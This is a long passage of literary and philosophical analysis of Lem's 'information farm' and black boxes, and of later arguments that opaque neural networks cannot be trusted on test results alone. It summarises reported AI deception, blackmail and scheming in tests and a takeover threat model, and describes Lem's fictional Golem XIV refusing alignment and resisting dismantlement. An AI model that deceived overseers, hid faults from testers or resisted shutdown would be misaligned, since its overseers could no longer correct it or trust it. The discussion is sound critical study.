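A fifth carrier could grow as 4.9*t*² + (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3). The extra part is zero after one, two and three seconds, so this carrier also passes all three sieves. After four seconds it reaches 84.4, while the ball has fallen 78.4 metres. A fourth sieve would remove it, but a similar rule could pass any fixed number of sieves. A physicist who saw the formula would suspect it, but the sieve compares only states and cannot detect that the rule is contrived. Testing many different falls at different moments would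 help, because a contrived rule is unlikely to fit them all. Discussing a simple machine that moves about until its parts work well, Lem noted that trial and error fails when a problem is too complicated or when a disturbance does its damage late, as radioactivity does (p. 384).

Selection among the second-generation carriers shows which variables matter. Suppose the class consists of balls weighing one, two and five kilograms, all heavy enough for air resistance to be negligible. The first-generation carriers represent both the ball's mass and the time since its release. One second-generation carrier leaves out the mass. For every ball, it reaches lengths of 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 at one, two and three seconds, so it matches all the first-generation carriers and survives. Another keeps the mass but leaves out the time. It can have only one length for each ball, so even if it matches at one second,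 it fails at two. The theory of the class is therefore that distance depends on time and not on mass.

The result depends on the choice of class. If the scholars had included feathers, a carrier that ignored the air would have failed. If they had included balls dropped on the Moon, where the distance is about 0.8*t*², the farm would have needed a more general theory in which the strength of gravity can vary. In modern notation that theory is *d* = ½*gt*², with *g* equal to about 9.8 on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon. The scholars on Lem's farm would start with a molecule that grew at the same rate as the balls fell, rather than with the formula.

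### Ashby's random variety

Ashby had also wanted to find answers by selection, but he started from pure chance. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that new ideas are easy to produce and that the hard part is choosing among them. A designer can have a machine do most of the choosing. A gardener who picks a sieve, for example, determines which stones stay behind without picking them out himself. Ashby also imagined a man who decides which of two plumbers to telephone, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

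Ashby wanted to treat the economy the same way. People would state what they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. The machine would keep changing the arrangements until it found a stable one that met those conditions. His homeostat worked on this principle, with about 300,000 random combinations of settings available.

To show how much chance can produce, Ashby took the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1, which has thirteen signs. If each sign could be any of fifty, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so seventy-three binary symbols are enough to specify the equation. He then treated the air in a cubic centimetre as a source of binary symbols, with each molecule giving one symbol if it turns left after a collision and the other if it turns right. By his calculation, these collisions produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

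Lem retold Ashby's example using the binomial theorem, which a butterfly might transmit in Morse code by fluttering its wings. He wrote that "a dozen or so" binary symbols would be enough (p. 260), but twelve allow only 4,096 different messages. He seems to have confused Ashby's thirteen written signs with the seventy-three binary ones.

Each additional binary symbol doubles the number of possible messages, so it halves the rate at which chance produces a particular one. As Ashby explained in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), ten spins of a coin have 1,024 possible results, although each spin has only two. If the air produces the 73-symbol equation 100,000 times a second, it produces a given message of 90 symbols about once a second and one of 115 symbols about once in seventeen months. For a message of 146 symbols, twice as long as the equation, the wait is about three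 billion years.

Lem wrote that poems and plays by Shakespeares not yet born form in the Earth's atmosphere and fall apart again in a split second (p. 261), but this greatly overstates what chance could produce. The atmosphere contains as much air as about 4 × 10²⁴ cubic centimetres at ground level. That is about 2⁸², so the whole atmosphere would add only 82 symbols to the 90 that a single cubic centimetre can produce in a second. Those 172 symbols are enough for about thirty letters, so chance might produce one short line of verse, but not a play.

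Lem objected instead that the valuable results are mixed up with billions of worthless ones (p. 261). Ashby also knew that the number of results was a problem, and the editors who introduced his paper noted that he discussed ways of dealing with it. But Lem preferred to begin with less variety and more order, as a fertilised egg does. He regarded mathematics as an existing source of ordered variety. Boole's algebra came before the digital computer that uses it, and Cayley invented matrices several decades before Heisenberg used them in quantum mechanics. Mathematicians produce the structures, and scientists select those that fit the world (pp. 261–262).

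Order reduces the search greatly. If prior knowledge fixes sixty of the seventy-three symbols in Ashby's equation, the remaining thirteen leave a machine 8,192 candidates to try instead of about 10²². The toy farm had the same advantage, since all its carriers began at the right length. The egg inherited its order from earlier organisms, but Lem's chemists would have to put order into the first carriers themselves, which is much of the work the farm was supposed to save.

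### What people would still have to do

Lem expected the farm to still need scientists. It would start from existing knowledge of which systems are worth studying, because evolving knowledge from nothing might take as long as the evolution of life (p. 260). Scholars would also choose the first variables (p. 265), and their choice would limit everything that followed because, as Lem describes it, the second generation can only drop variables. For example, if nobody had thought to record where a ball fell, the farm could not discover that gravity is weaker on the Moon.

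People would have to keep directing the farm after it had started. In a long note, Lem called it "mindless" and wrote that it would produce important and trivial information alike. It might discover how to travel between galaxies, or that someone could dye Jupiter's clouds golden (pp. 387–388). It could show what was possible, but people would have to decide whether to do it. Without their guidance, the farm would overwhelm its owners with useless results and make the information crisis worse.

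The finished theories would be less opaque than the black boxes Lem had discussed earlier. He wrote that each would be a general law people could translate into a language they understand (p. 266). They could read the law even though nobody would know how the carriers had arrived at it. In the toy farm, a chemist could measure the surviving carrier at several moments, and a mathematician could work out from the measurements that it grows as 4.9*t*².

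Lem's own example would provide less than this. He expected carriers to model three, five or six gravitating bodies and supply data about where the real bodies are (pp. 266–267). A navigator could read and use a list of positions, but it isn't a law. To get a law, someone would have to find a pattern in the positions, and the farm was meant for subjects in which people can't find one. Lem had already argued that a machine's theory of society might remain too difficult even after the machine had simplified it (p. 146).

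He also accepted that translation could fail completely. If a farm in the early Middle Ages had begun to deliver knowledge of atomic technology and radio astronomy, people could not have absorbed even a small part of it (p. 387). Lem concluded that the farm must not get too far ahead of the civilisation that owns it. But this restriction makes the farm less appealing, since people may most need it to find the knowledge furthest from what they already have.

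A readable theory might still be wrong about what lies behind the phenomena. Lem imagined two mathematicians in separate rooms (pp. 244–247). One plays the part of Nature and shows pairs of numbers through a window, and the other tries to predict them. Nature chooses among fifty operations, some of which depend on whether his left ear itches, and he always puts the smaller number first. In time, the second mathematician can find the fixed rules and estimate how likely the other changes are, and he may discover which operations Nature prefers. But he will never find what Lem called "an algorithm of the itching ear" (p. 247), and parts of his theory will correspond to nothing in the other room. A theory from the farm could have the same fault, because the sieves compare it only with what the instruments can record.

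Nobody knew how to make a carrier, and Lem didn't know where to look for the material. He compared himself to a man who taught the art of fighting dragons to a student who never found a dragon (p. 267). He expected the farm only in the distant future, if at all.

Computers offer a way around part of this difficulty. Lem wrote that a farm would be unnecessary if the signs in an equation on paper could act on one another, which he considered impossible (pp. 263–264). In a running program, stored numbers do change one another according to fixed rules, and Lem knew that a digital machine could imitate natural selection (p. 254). Researchers later wrote programs that breed equations in this way. These programs need no special molecules, but they have to calculate each step, whereas Lem wanted matter to do the work by itself.

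### The gardener and the scientist

Lem expected scientists to dislike the farm but later change their minds. A scientist who produces a substance inside a living organism wants to know how the organism makes it, whereas a technologist is satisfied to have the substance (p. 239). The technologist is like Lem's gardener, who only wants the apples. The scientist regards the technologist's attitude as a sin against "the Laws of Full Knowledge".

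The comparison works better for apples than for theories. A gardener only wants a good apple, and he can tell whether he has one as soon as he tastes it. But people want a theory to hold for cases they haven't yet observed, and its success in the sieves would be little evidence that it does.

In the book's Conclusion, dated August 1966, Lem asked whether he had merely modernised Ramon Llull's *Ars Magna*, a medieval scheme for producing knowledge by combining concepts, which Swift ridiculed in *Gulliver's Travels* (p. 359). He replied that his own devices already existed in nature and had passed a test lasting billions of years. He preferred chromosomes to brains as a model because they store more information in less matter and do not need formal language. Chromosomes from two parents can also combine directly, which Lem described as a confrontation between two partly different hypotheses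 about the future organism, whereas two brains cannot merge their contents (p. 360).

Lem then praised heredity as a language. Its letters are twenty amino acids, and it has produced viruses, hummingbirds and forests. It allows for conditions on the ocean floor and the quantum character of light. Lem wrote that "though it causes everything, it does not understand anything", and considered this lack of intelligence "much more productive than our wisdom" (p. 361). He thought the language worth learning "because it constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies".

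Heredity is good evidence that selection can produce working things without anyone understanding them. It is weaker evidence for the farm, because natural selection follows the rule that Lem had replaced on p. 259. Eyes work because animals that saw better left more offspring. An eye helps an animal find food and avoid danger, but it does not contain a theory of light that a physicist could apply to a telescope. The eye would be enough for someone who only wanted a working thing, but the farm was supposed to deliver the theory, and Lem had no example in nature of selection producing one directly.

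## What Lem and his interpreters later made of the idea

In his fiction, Lem often wrote about systems that arise by selection with nobody in charge. Most are swarms, minds or weapons, and few are theories. He explored more fully there than in *Summa Technologiae* what such systems do once they start working.

### A swarm, a demon and a philosopher

Lem's novel *The Invincible*, published in the same year as *Summa*, is about machines that nobody designed. A spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to an earlier crew. The ship's biologist, Lauda, suggests that an alien ship left robots there millions of years ago, and that the robots went on repairing themselves, competing and changing. The winners were tiny metal flyers. One flyer can do very little, but under threat they gather into clouds, and a cloud can wipe the memory of a person or a computer with a magnetic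 field. The crew examine some flyers and can plausibly explain how the swarm arose, but they cannot control it.

The swarm developed under nature's rule of survival, not the rule Lem wanted for his farm. Like the snail's shell, it protects itself and represents nothing outside itself. The crew can infer from its history that it will defend itself, but not how.

Lem made fun of a different problem in *The Cyberiad* (1965), a book of comic tales about two robot inventors. A pirate who robs travellers of information captures the inventors, and they build him a demon that watches the molecules in a little air. Whenever the collisions spell out something true, the demon writes it on paper tape. The pirate ends up buried in tape, reading facts that are nearly all useless to him. In *Summa*, Lem had complained that the valuable messages in the air are mixed with billions of worthless ones. The demon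 removes the false messages but keeps the trivial ones, so testing only for truth would not have spared the farm's owners the trivia.

Hayles (2013), in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, calls *Summa* and *The Cyberiad* mirror images. She argues that Lem based several *Cyberiad* stories on ideas he had scorned in *Summa* as ungrounded speculation. The demon only partly fits this pattern, because Lem took Ashby's molecules seriously and objected only to starting from pure chance.

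*Golem XIV*, which Lem first published in 1973 and later extended, comes closest to the farm. It consists mainly of lectures by a military supercomputer that has turned to philosophy. According to the foreword, engineers stopped building each new generation of machines themselves soon after 2000 and relied on an "invisible evolution of reason". Lem moved the breeding from a chemical liquid to a national computer network, which produces one machine mind after another out of symbols, mostly at night, when it has spare capacity.

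The army then tries to give the machines fixed values, including the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and obedience to the President. The experts who complained that Beer's steel mill had no "religion" might have asked for something similar. The army's attempt fails, and Golem XIV tells a panel of military experts that American supremacy does not interest it. It refuses to change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. Brown calls this a refusal to be "aligned", the word AI researchers use for a machine that pursues the aims its makers intended.

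The foreword adds that people are in no danger from Golem because it has no interest in power. This is weak reassurance, since the flyers on Regis III kill people without having any interest in power.

In its first lecture, Golem claims that organisms exist to carry the hereditary code, not the other way round. Lem.pl's *The Selfish Gene* (2015) treats this as a version of the theory in the biologist Richard Dawkins's book of the same name, which came out a few years after the lecture. Golem also considers the early organisms that lived on sunlight better engineered than the later animals that ate them. It complains that selection keeps whatever survives, including designs worse than earlier ones. At the end of *Summa*, by contrast, Lem had praised heredity for producing both viruses and hummingbirds.

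How far Lem agreed with Golem is uncertain. Lem.pl calls *Golem XIV* a summing-up of his philosophy, but quotes him as writing that he was typing "the most terrible, i.e. most brash" things anyone could think. In *The Summa and the Fiction*, Csicsery-Ronay (2013) reads the book as *Summa*'s vision of triumphant technological evolution, told by one of its beneficiaries. He pairs it with *His Master's Voice* (1968), in which scientists study a signal from space and run into the limits of human understanding. They make a strange substance from part of the signal without learning what the message means, much as Lem's gardener gets apples without understanding how the tree makes them.

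### Weapons that nobody inspects

Lem's essay "The Upside-Down Evolution", which appeared in English in *One Human Minute* (1986), is a fictional summary of a military history of the twenty-first century. Armies replace soldiers and expensive hardware with clouds of artificial insects. Their builders have noticed that real insects do complicated things with very few nerve cells, so they give up on artificial intelligence and aim for artificial instinct. The "evolution" of the title is mainly weapons becoming smaller, and engineers still design them. But people can no longer understand the war, because an attack may look exactly like a natural disaster, and a government cannot tell whether anyone has attacked it.

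In the novel *Peace on Earth* (1987), the weapons do evolve by themselves. The great powers have moved their arms race to the Moon, where automatic systems develop new weapons and test them against one another. The governments have agreed not to look, since a country that knew what its own sector contained would gain an advantage. In *Summa*, Lem had considered builders who had no need to know how a black box worked or could not find out, but not people who could find out and had promised not to. The governments become frightened only later, when they want to know whether the weapons could return to Earth and their probes do not come back.

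### Lem's own judgments

Lem regularly went back to *Summa*, revising it and adding commentaries, among them the afterword "Twenty Years Later" (1984). In one later comment, he compared the book to a climbing guide, whose author doesn't claim that every climber must reach every peak. He said he had written about what could happen, not what would. On those terms, the farm isn't a failed prediction just because nobody has built one, but Lem also can't claim much credit for predicting it if something similar turns up.

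In "Thirty Years Later" (1991), Lem claimed credit mainly for anticipating virtual reality rather than information farming. According to *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, in Electronic Book Review, he quoted at length from *Summa* to show that virtual reality was not a new idea, since he had discussed it as "phantomatics". Yee (1998), in *A Stanislaw Lem Reader*, similarly describes the essay as a look back at Lem's predictions about virtual reality. Lem also admitted that he had not been sure what he was trying to accomplish in *Summa*.

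Lem came closest to making a claim about evolving machines in a later interview. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, quotes his remark on George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a book about the evolution of machine intelligence. Lem called it solid work, "but he published it thirty years after me!" Leś suspects that Lem read the book hastily. Dyson looked for intelligence in the internet, which Lem despised, and started from an essay that Samuel Butler wrote in 1863. By the same reasoning, Butler was a century ahead of Lem.

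No passage has turned up in which Lem named neural networks or genetic algorithms, the standard form of evolutionary search, as the fulfilment of information farming. A likely place to find one is *Bomba megabitowa* ("The Megabit Bomb", 1999), which collects the computing essays he wrote in the 1990s for the Polish edition of *PC Magazine*. Borowski (2015), in *Po wybuchu bomby megabitowej II. Nowe czasy*, reads that collection mainly as expressing fear that experience, art and politics would move into artificial digital worlds.

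By then Lem had also changed his mind about technology in general. Okołowski writes that in the 1960s Lem considered it morally neutral, a tool that people could use well or badly, but later came to think that it feeds the stronger and greedier human drives while destroying the culture that restrained them. Lem's doubts were now about what people would do with any powerful technology, so they would have applied even to an information farm whose theories everyone understood. In *Stanisław Lem – spirala pesymizmu* (2001), Czapliński finds this late pessimism sometimes predictable and not very convincing.

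### What scholars disagree about

Scholars disagree about how literally to take *Summa*. Okołowski considers Lem a philosopher who also wrote novels. He finds one consistent body of thought in all the work, with the essays commenting on the fiction and the fiction illustrating the essays. Wittenberg (2013), by contrast, argues in *Indecision and Splendid Excess* that Lem never decided how biological and technological evolution are related, and that this indecision is a strength of *Summa*. In his reading, the book has several half-fictional speakers who do not all agree about the method or what follows from it.

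The question matters for the black box because Lem's two explanations of its builder's ignorance (pp. 97 and 103) conflict. A reader who follows Okołowski has to reconcile them, while one who follows Wittenberg could assign them to different voices and leave the conflict unresolved. That may be a good way to read a book, but someone deciding whether to build a regulator for an economy has to know which explanation is true.

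Lem's replies to critics also suggest that he meant the arguments in *Summa* as his own, not as the talk of invented characters. In 1965 the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* printed a discussion of the book in which Wacław Mejbaum attacked the idea of black boxes. Lem replied that the radicalism of this position astonished him, and that Mejbaum had launched an almost frontal assault on cybernetics. Leś compares Lem's replies to a thesis defence, in which he answered objections and admitted mistakes and simplifications.

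Readings of Lem also differ on whether he thought understanding was worth having. Wojewoda (2018), in *Człowiek w fantomatycznym świecie*, writes that Lem treated understanding as a biological surplus that further inventions would not need, because they would come from the computing power of machines. This description fits the black box better than the farm. Lem put his hopes for the farm in chemistry rather than computing, and he wanted its theories translated into a language people could understand (p. 266).

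Konior, in *Existential Technologies*, extends the problem of machines nobody understands to all technology. She stresses Lem's remark that people almost never fully know what they are doing, and she proposes the term "existential technologies" for those that alter the course of the species and do not fit ordinary moral categories. Her example of unforeseen results is Max Weber's account of Protestant asceticism, in which believers saved money to reject worldly pleasures and so helped to create consumer capitalism. But failing to foresee a technology's effects is different from not knowing how it works. Engineers understood the petrol engine very well and still did not foresee that it would lead to suburbs. If all technology is opaque in Konior's sense, that gives no particular reason to accept or refuse a machine whose inner workings are unknown.

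Konior quotes Lem's warning that anyone who "understands the consequences of decisions" and gains the power to make them must also bear responsibility for them, a responsibility evolution never had. A bred machine gives its owners that power without the understanding. Lem probably wouldn't have accepted their lack of understanding as an excuse, because in the same passage he criticised scholars who make discoveries and try to avoid answering for the consequences.

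Frelik (2013), in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae as Impossible Utopia*, objects that *Summa* completely ignores the social, economic and political setting of technology. That is too strong, because Lem was concerned about the workers in Beer's steel mill. The criticism is fairer when applied to information farming, since Lem said that scholars would choose what to study but did not say who would employ them or own the results.

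### Did Lem predict deep learning?

Lem correctly expected people to rely on machines that nobody had designed in detail and nobody could explain. He did not predict deep learning, although Brown writes that he "anticipated the deep learning revolution".

The best evidence for Brown's view is that Lem praised perceptrons and knew that they learned by a fairly simple procedure. But perceptrons already existed, so he was reporting on a current invention. The farm also lacks the correction after each mistake by which perceptrons learn, and trained networks depend on that kind of correction. Its sieves treat a nearly right carrier the same as a hopelessly wrong one and improve neither.

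Brown also relies on the closing line of *Summa*, which he first quotes as saying that evolution "constructs philosophers, while [design] constructs only philosophies". Brown put "design" where Lem wrote "ours", meaning human language, which Lem was comparing with the language of heredity. The line sums up Lem's admiration for chromosomes well, but it does not compare learning machines with programmed ones.

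Brown also cites Lem's giant gramophone, which holds a hundred trillion recorded answers and reminds him of chatbots (pp. 130–131). It cannot keep track of a conversation, so its designer keeps improving it until it can reason, and Lem asks when it became conscious. The passage is about consciousness arriving gradually. The designer knows what he is adding, which is the opposite of selection by results.

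Lem's fiction supports the comparison with language models better than his account of the farm does. In "A History of Bitic Literature", an invented survey of writing by machines published in 1973, a computer treats Dostoevsky's works as a shape in a space of meanings. It finds a gap in the shape and writes the missing novel. Present-day language models also represent words as positions in a many-dimensional space, and they can imitate an author's style. Lem gives no method for building the machine in his story.

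Even so, Lem's farm was supposed to bypass brains altogether, whereas language models learn mostly from what people have written. This also limits Brown's other claim, that Lem foresaw how alien machine minds would be. The foreword to *Golem XIV* describes a machine that has no personality of its own but can acquire any personality through contact with people. A language model can likewise adopt many characters, but it learned them from human writing, along with human errors and prejudices.

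In *On How to Farm Information*, Majewski considers biocomputers, which combine machinery with living matter, much closer to Lem's idea than quantum computers. He also mentions storing text in DNA. Both resemble the farm in their material, but text stored in DNA is information that somebody already had, and it does not develop or compete with other text. The farm's main purpose was to find theories that nobody had yet thought of. The programs that breed equations come nearer to that, since they vary and select their candidates and produce a formula that a scientist can read.

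## The later argument that opaque networks cannot be trusted

Lem thought people could sensibly use a machine that nobody understood, provided it gave good results. Many people who build and study neural networks now start from much the same facts but conclude that good results are not enough.

### The premises

Versions of the argument differ, but most contain these steps:

1. Nobody writes a network's weights. A training procedure sets them.
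2. Nobody can therefore read off what the network computes or what it aims at.
3. People can test the network in only a finite number of cases.
4. The network may act differently in other cases.
5. Good test results therefore do not establish that the network is safe.

An "aim" here is an outcome that the network's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the network has wishes.

The second step does not follow from the first alone. Nobody wrote the weight in the earlier one-weight example either, so the difficulty must come from the size of modern networks. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the American AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast such networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant.

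Few specialists deny that networks are opaque, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe one prominent denial. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president in 2023, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of networks at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later admitted, when pressed, that the claim was false.

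Testers cannot try every message a network might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of twenty words, and a computer that tried a billion a second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. Most of those messages are nonsense, so testers sample from the ones the network will receive. If they draw *n* cases at random and the network's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 10,000 faultless tests, the testers can be fairly confident that the network fails less than three times in 10,000. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail up to 300 times a day.

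The calculation also assumes that the network will keep receiving the same mixture of cases. If the mixture changes, a network that did well before may fail, just as the fifth carrier in the toy farm passed three sieves but would have failed a fourth.

Opacity matters because it removes the usual remedy for incomplete testing, which is reading the code. Testers can't cover every case of ordinary software either, but a programmer can read an ordinary program and find, for example, the line that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. Nobody can find such a line in a large network.

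The conclusion is modest, since a network may be safe even if nobody has shown that it is. Those who think opacity is dangerous have to say how much worse the situation is than a lack of proof of safety, and they disagree about that.

### Amodei's version

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares training an AI model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Growers choose the species, light, water and trellis, but they can't predict the plant's exact shape and find it hard to explain afterwards. The comparison is common. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg asking a question that Lem's gardener would have thought unnecessary. Of a tomato plant that somebody has watered and weeded, Wattenberg asks, "how on earth does that tomato plant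 work?"

Amodei thinks opacity needs an answer because people who can't explain a network can't predict what harm it might do, and so struggle to rule that harm out. For example, companies can only learn that a model can be tricked into giving out dangerous information by finding a trick that works. Lenders can't use an opaque model to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceitful system would behave well when observed. Amodei compares testing for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may reveal something but shouldn't be relied on.

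In that essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in real use. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that there was ample evidence that AI systems were unpredictable and difficult to control, and he listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours people had seen. Some of this evidence came from tests of Anthropic's own models, which don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. He also made the premise about untested cases more specific, writing that training might produce a fault that does not appear in tests or small-scale use, because the same model can behave differently in different circumstances.

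Amodei regards opacity as temporary. In 2025 he bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose a model's faults by looking inside it. He feared that very powerful systems might arrive first, perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they worked. He also said Anthropic hoped that being able to explain its models would give it a commercial advantage. The company therefore benefits if customers think the problem is serious and solvable, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources too.

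### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also starts from the idea that people grow AI systems rather than craft them. Soares told Mounk that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, everybody on the planet will most likely die.

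Besides opacity, the argument for this conclusion needs the claims that training will give such a system aims its makers did not want and that people will be unable to stop it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why he took no comfort from chatbots that mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many children, but their descendants invented contraception. In his account, a powerful AI would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect, even if the AI hated no one.

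According to Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, complain that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

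Amodei made a similar objection in 2026. He wrote that people who think disaster is inevitable mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that first-principles predictions about trained systems have often failed. He also disputed the assumption that an AI must pursue one narrow goal, since models pick up many humanlike characters from the writing they learn from. He still worried that some of the odd behaviours that training produces would be persistent and destructive, and he thought people could take this risk seriously without knowing exactly how it would happen.

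Opacity is therefore a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares too. If nobody can tell what a network aims at, nobody can be sure that it aims at something fatal. They could reply that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat a beginner. But that prediction was safe because people knew that Deep Blue chose its moves to win. Without similar knowledge of a network's aims, people have better grounds for Amodei's claim of a serious risk than for a forecast of extinction.

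Yudkowsky and Soares also expect less from research into the workings of networks. They guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be, but a guess that spans a factor of a hundred is weak evidence. Their better reason is that someone who can read what is going on inside an AI cannot necessarily change it, so even complete understanding might leave the makers with a system they knew to be dangerous and could not repair.

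### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

The American researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a program can be opaque in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), a paper about programs that classify things, such as spam filters and credit-scoring systems. A company or a government may keep the program secret. The people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the system may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even experts with full access can't follow it. Auditors can inspect secret code, and education can spread technical skill, but neither would explain a large network.

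Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with scale and form. Researchers know the rule by which training adjusts the weights, but this knowledge is too low-level to help much. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on it to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend.

Lem mainly meant the same kind of opacity, though the passenger in his lift only lacks technical skill. Burrell's scheme has no obvious place for Lem's designer, who has no need to know (p. 97).

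Lem also saw that rules against secrecy would not make such a machine understandable. In a section on "electrocracy", or rule by machine, he imagined a black box that runs a country's economy and detects that the population is growing too fast (pp. 104–106). It could secretly add a chemical that reduces fertility to the drinking water. The builders prevent this by making the box publish its plans and giving a human advisory board a "safety brake". The box then detects that population growth falls as more people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, so it promotes the medicine. It reports the correlation and conceals nothing. But the medicine causes a mutation that reduces fertility when combined with a second mutation, caused by a remedy for baldness. The box has no information about genes, so it can't report the danger. The board tests the medicine on animals that haven't taken the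 baldness remedy, so it finds nothing wrong.

### Drugs, animals and colleagues

People already rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Riders trust horses and employers trust accountants without knowing how the brains of either work. If a good record is enough in these cases, it seems unreasonable to demand more of a network.

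The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers develop the comparison with colleagues in Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI?* A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and nobody can trace another person's reasoning through them. People decide whether to trust one another by asking for reasons, changing the assumptions in a question, and comparing answers given at different times. Chater and Myers propose questioning AI in the same way, both before its release and throughout its use. They accept that a language model's explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, but psychologists have found that people also often invent plausible reasons for their choices without realising it.

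In this respect, a language model improves on Lem's steel-mill regulator, which could not answer questions about its decisions (p. 102). But Chater and Myers concede that a system could pass every check they propose and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its questioners. They defend questioning as a basis for practical trust, and think that making powerful systems safe also requires studying their internal workings.

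Opponents can point out that drugs, animals and colleagues have advantages over a new network, including a long record. Aspirin is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, and people have taken it for more than a century, whereas developers replace their models before anyone can observe them for long. But even a good record is evidence only about the kinds of case it includes. Thalidomide, which Lem mentions (p. 106), went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a safe sedative. Most adults tolerated it, but it deformed thousands of children whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy, and doctors recognised the cause only in 1961.

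After thalidomide, governments demanded more thorough drug tests, but American regulators still approve drugs without requiring anyone to know how they work. The comparison with drugs therefore supports strict testing of networks more clearly than it supports a demand for explanations. But drug companies can test a medicine on people much like those who will take it. Testing a general-purpose AI is harder, because its users can give it tasks that nobody thought to test.

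Horses and accountants also have limited power. A horse can throw its rider and a dishonest accountant can ruin a firm, but other people can usually stop the damage there. Amodei expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Since the copies share the same weights, they would all have the same faults. This objection depends on what people let a system do, so it has little force against a network that only sorts holiday photographs.

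The remaining difference between people and opaque networks is that people share a human nature. In *Why humans can't trust AI*, Bailey (2023) argues that people can trust one another because they understand how the human mind works, can predict behaviour and assume that most people have a moral sense. Stephen Downes replied with a parody, *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023), in which human beings are the alien minds with impenetrable inner workings. The parody is effective against the claim that people understand how the mind works, because nobody understands it in any detail. Bailey's better point, also printed in Scientific American, is that people can largely predict one another without knowing anything about neurons, because they share human experience.

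According to *Reasons not to trust AI*, people also evolved to notice signs that are hard to fake, such as the nervousness most people feel when they lie. An AI that appears calm and open on a video call gives no comparable evidence. This would explain why the same behaviour can justify trust in a colleague but not in a machine. But trust doesn't require a fully shared nature, since people trust guide dogs, whose nature they share only in part.

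No single advantage here is necessary for trust, since people trust drugs, which have no human nature, and new colleagues, who have no long record with the firm. A powerful new AI is unusual because it may lack all of these advantages. Being unable to explain something is also a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that biochemists understand internal organs far better than AI researchers understand their systems, even though the researchers can read every number in those systems and biochemists can't track every atom in an organ.

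### Where Lem and the later writers part

Lem's argument for using black boxes and the later argument against trusting them agree at the start and then diverge:

| Question | Lem on black boxes (pp. 93–99) | The later writers |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system come about? | People build it without a plan of its workings | Training sets the weights |
| Who knows how it works? | Nobody, mainly because nobody needs to | Nobody knows in enough detail, and people do need to |
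| What does success show? | The jumper who lands has solved the problem | The system worked in the cases people tried |
| What follows? | People can use it for its results | Its results do not establish that it is safe |

Lem called results "the only thing that is of importance to us" (p. 96). The later writers could largely agree, because they want to know how a system works mainly to predict what it will do. They disagree with him about how much one can infer from past results. The jumper has only one ditch to cross, whereas a regulator or a chatbot must keep working under new conditions.

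The later writers therefore add the premise that a system's results in the cases people have tried do not reliably predict its results in the cases that matter most. Without it their argument fails, because testers could safely assume that a system with a good record would do well in all other cases, and its opacity would do no harm. If Lem had included this premise on p. 96, he could not have concluded that results were enough.

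Lem accepted a very similar argument ten pages later, when he considered a machine that ran a whole society. In his example, the advisory board's experiments on the tooth medicine come out well but miss the harm. He also doubted that the safety brake would help much, because the board would seldom know when to use it and would throw society into chaos by using it too often (p. 105). He called the example a reductio ad absurdum of the highest regulator (p. 107). So he did not believe that good results suffice for every machine. He still allowed that a society might introduce "cybernetic rulers" with limited though extensive powers (p. 108), but he offered no test for deciding when their record was good enough.

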